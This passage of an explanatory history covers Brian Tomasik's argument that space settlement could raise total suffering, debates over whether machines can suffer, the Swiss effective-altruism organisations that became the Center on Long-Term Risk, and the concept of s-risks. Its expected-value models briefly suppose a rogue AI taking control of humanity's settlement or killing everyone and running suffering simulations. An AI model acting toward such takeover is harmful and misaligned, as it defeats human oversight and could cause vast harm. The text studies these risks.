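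Tomasik concedes that the terraforming part of his argument may matter little. He thinks terraforming would take at least thousands of years, while digital minds as capable as ours should arrive within a few hundred and would not need breathable planets.

Tomasik worries more about sentient simulations. A civilisation with enormous computers might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like, or run huge numbers of possible minds for science. If the simulated creatures were detailed enough to feel, their pain would be real. Rival AIs might also plan for war by simulating it. Game-playing programs already choose moves by playing out many possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, but their simulated soldiers are crude. An AI that needed accurate predictions of a real war might have to model the people in it in enough detail for them to suffer.

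Tomasik uses "suffering subroutines" to mean processes inside a larger computer system that might themselves suffer. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a program with rewards and penalties. An advanced AI might run immense numbers of such programs if they proved useful, and some might resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough that we would judge them to suffer. This could happen without any cruelty if the owners cared more about profit or power than about what went on inside their machines.

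The remaining source of suffering Tomasik considers is something nobody has thought of yet, such as a discovery in physics or neuroscience. He thinks it plausible that such "black swans" will account for most future suffering. This premise is odd because it contains nothing anyone could check. He relies on a general expectation that new power can both create and prevent suffering, and that people who want more life will usually be the ones who use it.

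An argument about energy underlies all four. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the sun's output, and living things use only a little of that. Settlers who surrounded stars with solar collectors could run vastly more computation than biology does now. Even if their computers produced only a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the Earth now does per unit of sunlight it receives, using the sun's whole output would produce about 2,000 times as much suffering as the Earth does. Tomasik concludes that settlement would probably raise total suffering even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and humanity were committed to rescuing them.

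This is the most persuasive step in the argument, because it does not depend on guessing which kind of mind a future civilisation will run. But it requires an estimate of the density of suffering, which nobody knows. If a civilisation's computers felt nothing, or felt only pleasure, that density would be zero, and using two billion times as much energy would still produce no suffering.

### The 70% estimate

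Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that humans or their descendants, if they settle space, will cause more suffering than they prevent. The estimate counts only suffering and excludes any gains that suffering reducers might make by bargaining with supporters of settlement. He notes that settlement would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people feel this makes up for the added suffering. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the future is to be bad overall, and a classical utilitarian could accept it and still think settlement excellent.

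A 70% probability that settlement would increase suffering is not enough to calculate its expected effect, which also depends on how large the increases and reductions would be. For example, if settlement had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of preventing three, it would prevent 0.2 units in expectation. The energy argument makes such a pattern unlikely, because settlers could create more suffering with every star they use but could relieve only suffering that would otherwise exist.

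He allows for one large exception, in which space settlement could reduce suffering. He sees perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would count many ordinary physical processes as suffering. If so, much of the universe might already be full of suffering, and a technically advanced civilisation might learn to rearrange matter to reduce it. Most people would support this if it required little sacrifice from them.

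Tomasik doubts that suffering would fall if a runaway AI, such as a paperclip maximiser, killed everyone and replaced all alien wildlife with paperclips. He argues that an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity would also do science, run experiments on sentient creatures and need great numbers of robots, possibly sentient ones, to run its mines and factories. Some such AIs would cause more suffering than a friendly one and others less. He takes the comparison no further there, but he and others later returned to it.

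### If aliens settle instead

If humans stay on Earth, another civilisation may settle the same region of space later, and Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average alien. To judge whether human settlement might then be the lesser evil, he gives the outcomes invented scores: 0 for an empty region, −0.5 for settlement guided by human compassion, and −1 for settlement by aliens. If *P* is the probability that aliens would settle the region if humans did not, leaving it alone has an expected score of −*P*. On these figures, human settlement is better whenever *P* is above 0.5.

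But humans might lose control of their own settlement. Let *Q* be the probability that uncaring forces take it over, such as a rogue AI or the competitive agents Bostrom described, and suppose they do as much harm as aliens would. Tomasik sets *Q* at 0.5, which he considers too low, given how often power on Earth has changed hands. Settlement from Earth then has an expected score of

−1 × 0.5 + (−0.5 × 0.5) = −0.75,

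and it beats staying at home only if *P* is greater than 0.75. With *Q* at 0.8 the threshold would be 0.9.

He then lets a rogue AI's score differ from that of the aliens, and calls it *H*. It is negative if the AI causes suffering and zero if it causes none. Aliens may lose control to their own AI as easily as humans do, so he applies *Q* to both. With *Q* at 0.5, settlement from Earth scores 0.5*H* − 0.25, and settlement by aliens, if they come, scores 0.5*H* − 0.5. Earth's settlers do better if

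0.5*H* − 0.25 > *P* × (0.5*H* − 0.5).

Doubling both sides and dividing by *H* − 1 gives *P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1). The inequality reverses because *H* − 1 is negative.

| Rogue AI's score *H* | Settlement from Earth | Settlement by aliens, if they come | *P* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −3 | −1.75 | −2 | 0.875 |

In every row, humans do better than aliens by 0.25, which is all that human compassion contributes. The harm humans cause if no aliens would have come grows as *H* gets worse. The threshold therefore rises towards 1, and on these figures it never falls below 0.5 unless a rogue AI does some good.

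Tomasik thinks it is hard to be more than 75% sure that aliens would come. We see no sign of them, and an obstacle known as the Great Filter may stop nearly all life from reaching other stars. But he mentions an argument that the probability is quite high, and he says calculations like these are a main reason he remains unsure whether settlement from Earth would be good or bad.

The scores are more doubtful than the algebra. Tomasik chose −0.5 for the sake of argument, and he suspects that humans might do worse than aliens, because people would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to suffer in a way we recognise. If human-led settlement scored below −1, no value of *P* would favour it. Rogue AI cannot change this comparison in his model, because both sides face it equally.

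### Could later generations stop, or be kinder?

One reply to Tomasik's argument is that nobody has to decide now whether to settle space. If humanity survives and learns more, it can settle space if that turns out to be good and stay on Earth if not, whereas extinction rules out both. This option-value argument appeals to people with very different views of the future because it seems to require only that our descendants will know more than we do.

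Tomasik answers that the option is valuable for reducing suffering only if the people who hold it would use what they learn to reduce suffering. If someone discovered a vast new source of computing power, he thinks most people would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. His earlier doubts about control also count against the argument, since a rogue AI would not debate whether to stop.

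Tomasik thinks waiting and learning might produce gains large enough for the winners to compensate the losers, and suffering reducers could ask for concessions in return. He is also drawn to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. Everyone could then examine the arguments, and volunteers might experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. If reducing suffering were the most compelling moral view, others would come to see it. He considers such a process unlikely, because those who seize power have rarely asked what everyone else would want on reflection.

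One reason to hope that future people will be kinder is that, on most accounts, humans now care about more of their fellow creatures than they once did. In a 2016 interview, Tomasik and Nam discussed whether this counts as progress. Tomasik doesn't believe in moral truths that exist independently of what anyone wants, so he measures progress against his own values. He observed that the winners of past struggles naturally prefer their own morals to those of the people they replaced. If this pattern continues, whoever wins will set the values that govern the future. He adds in the 2011 essay that powerful agents gain little by caring about weak ones unless they face steady social pressure to do so.

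Kindness would still help, and Tomasik's model can be used to estimate how much. If our descendants became so kind that human-led settlement caused no suffering, but *Q* stayed at 0.5 and the score for rogue AI at −1, settlement from Earth would score −0.5. The probability of aliens would still have to exceed 0.5 for settlement to be the better choice. In this model, the risk that nobody kind will be in charge matters more than how kind people are.

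That danger is an assumption, however, and if *Q* were close to zero, the outcome would depend almost entirely on kindness. Most of the suffering he describes would be a by-product that nobody wants. If engineers could build a subroutine that did the same work without pain and with few extra resources, even mildly benevolent people would presumably use it. His example of meat-eaters points the other way, since many people in rich countries could eat cheaply without meat and still do not choose to. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a slight preference against suffering would achieve in a very rich civilisation, and neither has much beyond analogies to settle it.

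### Whether pleasure costs as much energy as pain

Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Reflective Disequilibrium, March 2012) imagines a civilisation that designs computing hardware to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. He called this hardware "hedonium", and hardware designed in the same way for pain "dolorium". He thought that if a galaxy spent a sizeable share of its energy on either, ordinary human and animal life would be negligible in a utilitarian calculation, because life on Earth produces feeling at a very low density. Even computers built for other purposes would matter far less than hedonium or dolorium.

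By default, Shulman expected that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. People may find this hard to believe because the worst pains they know seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes that difference to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one act of sex adds very little to its reproductive success, so natural selection made the injury hurt more than the sex pleases. An engineer trying to maximize pleasure would not face this constraint.

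If he is right, a classical utilitarian can be fairly optimistic, because the future is good as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Some would want hedonium for themselves, and few would want dolorium. Tomasik's 70% figure covers only suffering, so hedonium doesn't change it, but his argument would be less persuasive to classical utilitarians, because wild animals and subroutines would be a small part of what matters to them. Suppose a civilisation uses ten units of energy on hedonium and one on dolorium, and each unit yields the same amount of feeling. A classical utilitarian scores the result 9, while a weak negative utilitarian scores it 0 at *w* = 10 and below zero at any larger weight.

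In the comments under Reflective Disequilibrium, the essayist Gwern pointed out that stimulating a nerve easily causes terrible pain while pleasure is hard to induce, and suggested that pain might correspond to disordered states, of which there are many more. Shulman answered that this too reflects how evolution wired animals, and that artificial minds need not copy it. Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, argued that a future with a lot of hedonium might also contain a lot of dolorium, because a powerful group that wanted to make hedonium would be an obvious target for extortion by a rival threatening to make dolorium. He added that where civilisations compete to reproduce, neither may get much energy, because both waste resources. Shulman replied by asking whether threats of torture would be any more common than promises of pleasure.

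Knutsson replied in 2017 that the question has no clear meaning until someone says what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compared it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Some philosophers define the unit as the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for a computer. A machine built to produce as many tiny noticeable differences as possible might not seem to us to be suffering badly. He also noted that hardware for pain might be cheaper to design even if hardware for pleasure ran equally well.

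His criticism undermines any exact claim that pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce. It doesn't support the view that pain takes fewer, because that view also needs a common unit for comparing the two, and there isn't one. The Center for Reducing Suffering goes further and, on grounds close to Gloor's tranquilism, doubts that any pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. Strict tranquilism gives no reason to create hedonium, however intense its pleasure.

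### Whether machines could suffer

The claims about simulations, subroutines and hedonium all assume that computers can feel. In 2008, writing as Dawrst, Tomasik said it was "not at all obvious" to him that this was possible. In 2016 he was much less doubtful. He had become a functionalist, meaning he thought that a mind consists in what a system does and not in what it is made of. On this view, a program that did everything relevant that a suffering brain does would suffer.

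He also came to think that the word "conscious" works like "just". In the conversation with Tomasik and Nam, he said that most people agree on clear cases of injustice but can argue about borderline ones, and that no hidden fact settles who is right. Neuroscience can show what goes on inside a system, but whether a simple system's states count as suffering is largely a moral question.

In October 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, by then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, interviewed Tomasik for a study of which beings deserve moral concern. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), they agreed on a great deal. Both were functionalists, and both expected no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems. But Muehlhauser thought a system needed certain features, working together in the right way, to be conscious at all. Tomasik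 thought everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree, so that a human might fit it 99% and an electron perhaps 0.01%.

Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses other concepts this way. The idea of furniture has fuzzy edges, but an electron is not slightly furniture, and someone who loves modern brutalist buildings in Ukraine has no reason to feel slight affection for sea slugs. Tomasik agreed about ordinary speech, but thought the tiny degrees matter to anyone trying to maximise or minimise something, because a tiny weight can be multiplied by a huge number, such as the roughly 10^80 electrons in the universe.

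Whether suffering subroutines matter morally depends on this dispute. Suppose an AI runs a trillion copies of a program, and each deserves a billionth of the concern due to a human. Together they deserve as much concern as 1,000 people. But if each copy falls below Muehlhauser's line and deserves no concern, the trillion copies together deserve none either. The threat of suffering in detailed simulations of animals or people depends much less on the dispute, because a functionalist who draws a line somewhere would still put a faithful copy of a human brain above it. Subroutines are therefore a weaker case for machine suffering than simulations.

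Tomasik had only rough ideas about how to set the weights. For a program, one could compare its length or the number of steps it takes with what a human-like AI would need. For animals, one could compare numbers of neurons or the square roots of those numbers. A creature with a millionth of our neurons would count for a millionth of a person by the first method and a thousandth by the second. Muehlhauser thought size didn't matter. He would not care about a gigantic table that merely listed the right response to every input, even though it might use far more computation than a brain. Tomasik found it unappealing that suffering in basic physics might outweigh everything else, and gave weight to other theories to limit this.

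Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group looking for a mathematical theory of experience, criticized the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (Johnson, 2017). He respected FRI's aims and Tomasik personally, but he argued that if there is no fact about what counts as suffering, people who disagree about it have no way to reach agreement. Tomasik believes many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky, who holds a similar view of consciousness, was confident that they do not. Johnson argued that if functionalists cannot settle the case of a dog, they will not settle the case of an AI. Max Daniel, FRI's executive director, replied that the concept of a table is just as vague and that this troubles nobody. Johnson answered that people use "table" in familiar settings, whereas FRI wanted to apply "suffering"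 to simulated brains and video game characters.

Johnson thought a different objection was fatal. When a bag of popcorn is shaken, there is some contrived way to interpret the kernels' movements as a computation in which someone is being tortured. Other interpretations contain no torture. If suffering is computation, and there is no fact about which computation a physical object performs, then there is no fact about whether anyone suffered. Tomasik had already written that there is no objective answer to which computation a system performs, though he told Johnson that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others.

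That reply is better than it may sound, because a computer running a program would also have given the right output for other inputs, while the popcorn matches the computation only because somebody chose the reading afterwards. Johnson agreed that some readings are more natural, and asked the institute to work out systematically which ones. Even real computers raise harder cases. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked whether a machine that ran a simulated brain three times, to guard against errors, would create three experiences or one. This matters for Tomasik's argument, which is about amounts of suffering, because nobody can say how much suffering a galaxy of computers contains without answering that question.

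Johnson did not show that machines cannot suffer. His own theory ties pleasure to a kind of mathematical symmetry, and he presented it as a risky prediction that might prove wrong. He also said that much of his criticism applied to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. The same uncertainty affects Shulman's hedonium, because anyone who cannot tell whether a computer is in pain also cannot tell whether it is happy.

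## The German-speaking groups and the Foundational Research Institute

While Tomasik published his essays on his own website, people in Switzerland who shared much of his outlook were building organisations, one of which still pays researchers to work on future suffering. They also campaigned for animals, collected donations from poker players and brought about a city vote on Zurich's development aid. Their accounts can be used to check how much of this work concerned AI.

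### Bodies with similar names

In 2013 the main organisation was GBS Switzerland, an association in Basel and a chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. According to the foundation's *Effective Altruism*, the two ran their effective altruism project jointly at first.

Another association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland, funded the same projects. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page, there were two associations because Effective Altruism Switzerland could offer donors a tax deduction slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland could. It therefore received some large early donations and hired some of the staff.

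In November 2015 GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and money to a foundation in Basel, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation, or EAF). Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved the following month. The present Effective Altruism Switzerland, which has the same name and abbreviation (EACH), is a different body. It is the Swiss branch of the international movement and has around 200 active members and two full-time organisers.

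An association in Berlin had the same German name as the Basel foundation, with "e.V." (registered association) added. The name is misleading because "Stiftung" means foundation.

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a project of these organisations for most of its existence. Volunteers did all its work in 2013. GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland carried out its activities in 2015, and EAF ran it after that. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, the center began as an EAF project, but FRI predates EAF's takeover of the Swiss work by more than two years.

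| Body | What it was | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | Basel association, chapter of the German foundation | Handed its work to EAF in November 2015; inactive since |
| Effective Altruism Switzerland (old) | Basel association, funded the same projects | Dissolved 15 December 2015 |
| Effective Altruism Switzerland (present) | Swiss branch of the international movement | Still active |
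| Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) | Basel foundation | Took over in November 2015; in liquidation since 16 December 2024 |
| Foundational Research Institute (FRI) | Research project | Began July 2013; changed its name on 6 March 2020 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | FRI's new name, then a British charity | Registered 7 July 2021; took over operations at the end of 2021 |

### Student groups and animal politics

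Much of the early activity took place at universities. Lucius Caviola, a co-founder and former director of EAF, gave a talk at the University of St. Gallen in 2012 on how to choose a career that does the most good. By 2014 GBS Switzerland had a group called frei denken uni basel ("think freely, University of Basel"), which held 20 talks and meetups that year. Two other groups, both called THINK, held 11 events in Bern and nine in St. Gallen. The association also ran two three-day camps, helped to organise the Denkfest conference, and published around 70 posts on its blog.

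Swiss effective altruists were already known abroad for their interest in animals. In a post for The Life You Can Save, an organisation founded by Peter Singer, a writer thought their biggest success so far was briefly banning meat from their university cafeteria, which led to 150 articles in the national press and a talk show appearance. The writer had noticed more animal activism among effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden than in English-speaking countries.

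GBS Switzerland took this into politics with Sentience Politics, a project it started in 2013 to campaign for all beings that can feel. In Switzerland, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote. Sentience Politics used this right to demand more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens, and its supporters included several members of the federal parliament and a former member of the government. The Giordano Bruno Foundation justified the choice of target on the grounds that people slaughter around 60 billion farm animals a year, most of them after a painful life, and that changing what canteens serve takes comparatively little effort.

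Some cities answered the canteen initiatives with counterproposals, which passed but called only for "sustainable" or "environmentally friendly" food and left out the words "plant-based" and "animal-friendly". An initiative to give primates basic rights won 25.3% of the vote, and a proposed national ban on factory farming won 37%. By then Sentience Politics was independent of EAF, which had spun it off in 2017.

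### The poker players

Adriano Mannino, the philosopher who had argued with Muehlhauser and Beckstead on LessWrong, found that many Swiss people disliked the idea of ranking charities. Some newspapers wrote that people should praise all altruism equally. *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein 2014), a report for American public radio, describes how Mannino looked for people who had money and were comfortable with rankings.

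He found them among professional poker players. Liv Boeree, who had once won a $1.6 million prize, and some of her colleagues had been asking themselves what they contributed to the world. Friends put her in touch with Mannino, and she went to Switzerland, had dinner with his group and was convinced.

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) began in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Its members pledged to give at least 2% of their winnings to charities that REG considered especially effective. Around 50 professional poker players joined in the first months, and Martin Jacobson wore a REG patch when he won that year's world championship.

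Sources differ on who founded REG. The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* names the players Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber. The Giordano Bruno Foundation said its Swiss chapter had founded REG together with the players. This fits Goldstein's report better, and GBS Switzerland's accounts confirm that the association paid REG's costs.

By the end of 2017 REG had raised around €3 million from the poker world. Caviola's *Effective altruism* gives a later total of over $14 million. Most of the money came from a few players who bet very large sums. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledged that more effort in poker no longer brought in more money, and that attempts to copy the model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance had failed. The staff decided to spend more time advising wealthy donors instead.

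Some of this money went to AI research, though Goldstein mentioned only deworming and malaria nets among REG's recommendations. By 2017 the online poker companies PokerStars and 888poker had given over $300,000 through REG, much of which went to AI safety work at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

### The beginnings of FRI

On 11 July 2013, Tomasik started a poll on Facebook to choose a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. FRI dates its founding to that month, and its web address followed on 30 August, according to Timelines. The institute had no expenses in 2013 and spent $28,422 in 2014.

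The research also appeared on a blog, Crucial Considerations, whose web address dates from 30 November 2014. A crucial consideration is an idea that would drastically change one's priorities if it were true. Tomasik's forecast about space would be one for someone who had been trying to prevent human extinction. Timelines describes the site as one of FRI's blogs, whereas GBS Switzerland listed it as its own project, with research done in collaboration with FRI. The two organizations shared so much staff and money that the distinction probably mattered little.

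FRI's researchers included David Althaus, Max Daniel, Caspar Oesterheld and Lukas Gloor, who wrote the paper on tranquilism. Another, Kaj Sotala, was among the recipients of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI, which announced them in July 2015. His grant came from outside the Swiss network at a time when such work was still a very small part of the Swiss budget.

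### What the money went to

In 2013 GBS Switzerland passed about 70% of its spending on to other organisations and used about 25% for Sentience Politics. The Swiss organisations' combined accounts for the next two years are more detailed.

| Use | 2014 (CHF) | Share | 2015 (CHF) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 62.2% | 728,067 | 65.0% |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 14.1% | 112,431 | 10.0% |
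| Outreach (2014: movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 13.9% | 131,413 | 11.7% |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 6.0% | 75,166 | 6.7% |
| Research (2015: FRI) | 29,204 | 3.7% | 72,261 | 6.5% |
| Total | 795,369 | 100% | 1,119,338 | 100% |

Research received the least money in both years. In 2014 the animal campaigns alone got almost four times as much. Not all of the research was about AI, since FRI also worked on ethics and on how to compare causes. Grants may have included some money for AI organisations, though, because donors could choose which international charities to support and the board followed all their wishes in 2014. Any such sum was probably small, because none of the six charities that the Giordano Bruno Foundation listed as recipients of the joint project's support that year worked on AI. Four of them fought poverty and disease, and the other two, GiveWell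 and Animal Charity Evaluators, assessed charities.

Donors directed the grants, so the remaining spending is a better guide to the organisers' own priorities. Research made up about 10% of it in 2014 and 18% in 2015, so AI was a side interest even by this measure.

This is surprising, because Mannino had agreed with Beckstead in July 2013 about how much the long-term future matters. But spending is an imperfect measure of belief. FRI's first six months of work cost nothing because volunteers did it, and a few people writing essays need much less money than a political campaign. The organisers may also have expected the animal campaigns to help the far future, as Tomasik did when he paid for leaflets against factory farming. The published case for Sentience Politics, however, rested on the animals alive today.

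### The discussion paper on artificial intelligence

On 12 November 2015, the month it took over GBS Switzerland's work, EAF published a discussion paper in German on the opportunities and risks of AI. Its best-known author was Thomas Metzinger, a philosophy professor at Mainz and one of the philosophers Knutsson later cited against Ord. His co-authors were Mannino, then EAF's co-president; the EAF researchers Althaus, Gloor and Jonathan Erhardt; and Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel.

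In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015), Mannino, Althaus and colleagues divided their subject by time, beginning with algorithms already in use, such as self-driving cars and programs that help diagnose cancer. They thought these could save many lives, but warned of sudden failures where many algorithms interact quickly, as in the stock market crash of 2010, when leading shares lost over 90% of their value within minutes and then recovered. They borrowed four design principles from Yudkowsky and Bostrom: people should be able to understand how an AI works and predict what it will do, the AI should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

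Their main worry for the next ten to twenty years was unemployment. They cited a 2013 estimate that machines could probably do 47% of American jobs within that time, and suggested studying a basic income. They also thought it likely that by the end of the century an AI would exceed human intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. Because such a system need not share human goals, they called it an existential risk, and thought even a small probability of so great a harm deserved serious attention.

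The paper makes six recommendations:

1. Promote a factual public debate about AI.
2. Adapt the law, and oblige manufacturers to invest more in safety.
3. Examine whether welfare systems can cope with automation.
4. Fund research on the risks of AI.
5. Work towards international research collaboration, on the model of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to reduce the danger of an arms race.
6. Put certain research on brain-like AI under the supervision of ethics committees, as with animal experiments.

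The authors rejected a general ban on risky AI research, since they expected the work to move quickly to countries with lower standards.

Only the proposal for ethics committees deals with suffering in machines. It covers projects that develop or test self-improving systems modelled on the brain, if the systems would very probably be able to suffer. This category is much narrower than Tomasik's suffering subroutines because it requires both a resemblance to the brain and a high probability of suffering.

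The paper's summary does not ask readers to accept that suffering matters more than happiness, so someone who feared only human extinction could have endorsed it. This may be why the paper attracted Metzinger, a professor from Mainz, and some attention outside the movement. An interview with him about the paper appeared in the book *Unsere digitale Zukunft* ("Our digital future") under the title *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*.

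### The shift towards research in 2016

In 2016, EAF received CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations. The board gave almost half of this, CHF 438,622, to FRI. Outreach received CHF 279,592, Sentience Politics CHF 90,630 and REG CHF 69,073. The board based the division on donors' interests and preferences, and on its own view of how effective the projects were and how much more money each could use.

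Donors who earmarked their gifts in 2016 gave mostly to other projects. Of their CHF 372,375, FRI received only CHF 52,394, or 14%, while Sentience Politics and REG received about CHF 135,000 each. FRI therefore owed its new position largely to the board.

Research's share grew less sharply than the rise from 6.5% to half within a year suggests. The 2015 total includes all the money passed on to other charities, while the 2016 figure covers only unrestricted donations to EAF's own projects. If grants are excluded in every year and all income is counted for 2016, research received about 10% in 2014, 18% in 2015 and 39% in 2016. The comparison is still rough, because the 2015 figures record spending and the 2016 figures record income. But research clearly went from the smallest project to the largest in two years.

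FRI remained EAF's largest project. For 2018, EAF budgeted CHF 318,188 for FRI, a third of the total, and expected it to employ the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff. Only one of FRI's six planned areas of work, "worst-case AI safety", was entirely about AI. Another was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, partly with future AI systems in mind. The rest were ethics, surveys of what people believe about creating new lives, comparing causes, and an unusual proposal by Oesterheld about cooperating with agents in other universes.

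### The Zurich ballot

EAF's largest political success came from its older interest in global poverty. In spring 2016 it launched an initiative asking Zurich to give 1% of the city's budget to highly effective aid projects. Volunteers and paid helpers, most of them animal rights activists whom EAF already knew, had six months to collect 3,000 signatures by hand. They submitted the signatures at the city hall in November.

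Jonas Vollmer, who worked on the initiative for EAF, acknowledged its faults in *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*. The proposal would have raised the city's aid budget from about $3 million to $87 million a year, and it relied too heavily on randomised trials as evidence of what works. Vollmer blamed these faults on disagreements within EAF that nobody had taken the time to resolve. The city council and influential charities reacted badly, and he put the proposal's chance of winning a vote below 1%.

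Swiss cities often answer an initiative with a milder counterproposal. The first draft of Zurich's counterproposal did not mention effectiveness. In June 2018 Vollmer presented EAF's case to the council's finance commission and promised to withdraw the original initiative in return for changes. The council then agreed on a budget of $5–17 million a year and a rule that the city should consider scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness when it awards grants. The vote was 79 to 38, with only the right-wing parties against.

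On 17 November 2019, 69.7% of voters approved the counterproposal, on a turnout of 36%. It tied the amount to the city's tax revenue, and Vollmer expected the budget to rise to about $8 million a year. Caviola mistakenly describes the result as 1% of the city's budget, which was the proposal EAF had withdrawn.

Vollmer estimated that EAF had spent about $25,000 in cash and $190,000 worth of senior staff time, and had raised development funding with a present value of $20–160 million. By his estimate, each dollar spent had raised the equivalent of $1.40 to $50 in donations to GiveWell's top-rated charities. He credited EAF with the whole increase and assumed that the city would keep up the spending for around 50 years, so the lower end seems safer. The effect also depended heavily on how officials would apply the new rule, and Vollmer expected much of the additional money to go to large local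 charities.

He added that EAF now had a different focus and could not spend much time making sure the city carried out the decision. He also thought the campaign looked less attractive to people who put the long-term future first.

### From Basel to Berlin and London

That focus had been changing along with EAF's location. EAF was still based in Basel when it launched the Zurich initiative, but by the end of 2017 its staff worked remotely or from an office in Berlin. It supported 32 local groups in the German-speaking countries and had held conferences in Berlin in 2016 and 2017. According to the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus*, the German foundation handed the joint project over completely to EAF at the end of 2017.

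EAF then gave up most of the work it had inherited. Sentience Politics had already left, and a project on wild animal suffering had its own budget from earmarked donations. EAF had budgeted CHF 268,571 for community work in 2018, more than for anything except FRI, but it handed that work to others during the year. The remaining staff focused on research into extreme future suffering and moved to Primrose Hill in London, where they hoped to find and keep researchers more easily and to work with people in London and Oxford.

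On 6 March 2020 they publicly dropped the names "Foundational Research Institute" and "Effective Altruism Foundation". The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the first had struck them and others as confusing and grandiose for a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute". The second was easily confused with the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford and no longer described their work. Their search for a new name started from a list of over 600 ideas.

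The center left the word "suffering" out of its new name and put it in the tagline and mission statement, because it had found that academics tend to associate the word with charity work or activism on present-day problems. Tomasik had put the word in his website's name, but he was addressing the general public, whereas the center wanted to recruit researchers. The center also appointed Jesse Clifton as research director and published a research agenda on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems.

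The group kept the EAF name for its legal bodies, so for a time a Basel foundation and a British charity shared it. The Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, from the official register for England and Wales, dates the charity's registration to 7 July 2021 and lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" as its previous name. The center's operations moved to the charity at the end of 2021. The Basel foundation went on collecting donations for the center for a while, entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024 and ceased operations in 2025. Its last president was David Althaus, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on AI.

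EAF's charter had committed it to reducing poverty and animal suffering, improving international cooperation and promoting a responsible approach to future technologies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* gives the mission as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI. The ethical priority has changed less, as the center still puts reducing involuntary suffering first, including the suffering of animals and possible artificial minds.

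Its trustees include Max Daniel, who once directed FRI, and Tobias Baumann, who wrote for it. Its funders include individual donors and institutions such as Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

The center budgeted much less for 2023 than for 2022 because it had raised less than it needed. Its spending still rose, from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. Over the same period its income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million, leaving a small deficit in 2024. It spent more than thirty times as much that year as FRI had cost in 2015.

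## Astronomical suffering as a category of risk

Tomasik had called his 2011 essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, but people who worked on the far future had no common word for the outcomes he feared. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, supplied one in September 2016. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* defined "suffering risks", or s-risks, as risks that some event would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than there has ever been on Earth. In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term.

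Althaus and Gloor wanted a separate term for risks of astronomical suffering because Bostrom's "existential risk" covers both an empty universe and a universe full of misery. Many people had also come to use "existential risk" to mean "extinction risk". Althaus and Gloor quoted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which in 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". This usage makes it easy to treat survival as success without asking how much suffering the survivors' civilisation would contain.

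### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

An existential catastrophe can happen without anyone dying out, and a future can contain astronomical suffering without being an existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and space stays empty | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI kills everyone, then runs vast numbers of suffering simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
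| A permanent tyranny confines a small population to Earth | No | Yes | No |
| A permanent tyranny spreads through space and torments most of its subjects | No | Yes | Yes |
| An event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones | No | No | Yes |

The last row is Althaus and Gloor's own example. The 10^25 victims would outnumber today's insects by ten million to one, using Tomasik's estimate of 10^18 insects, so the event is plainly an s-risk. But there would be only one victim for every ten billion happy beings, and the civilisation would have achieved nearly everything it could. Althaus and Gloor therefore did not call it an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would be better still if the victims were happy too.

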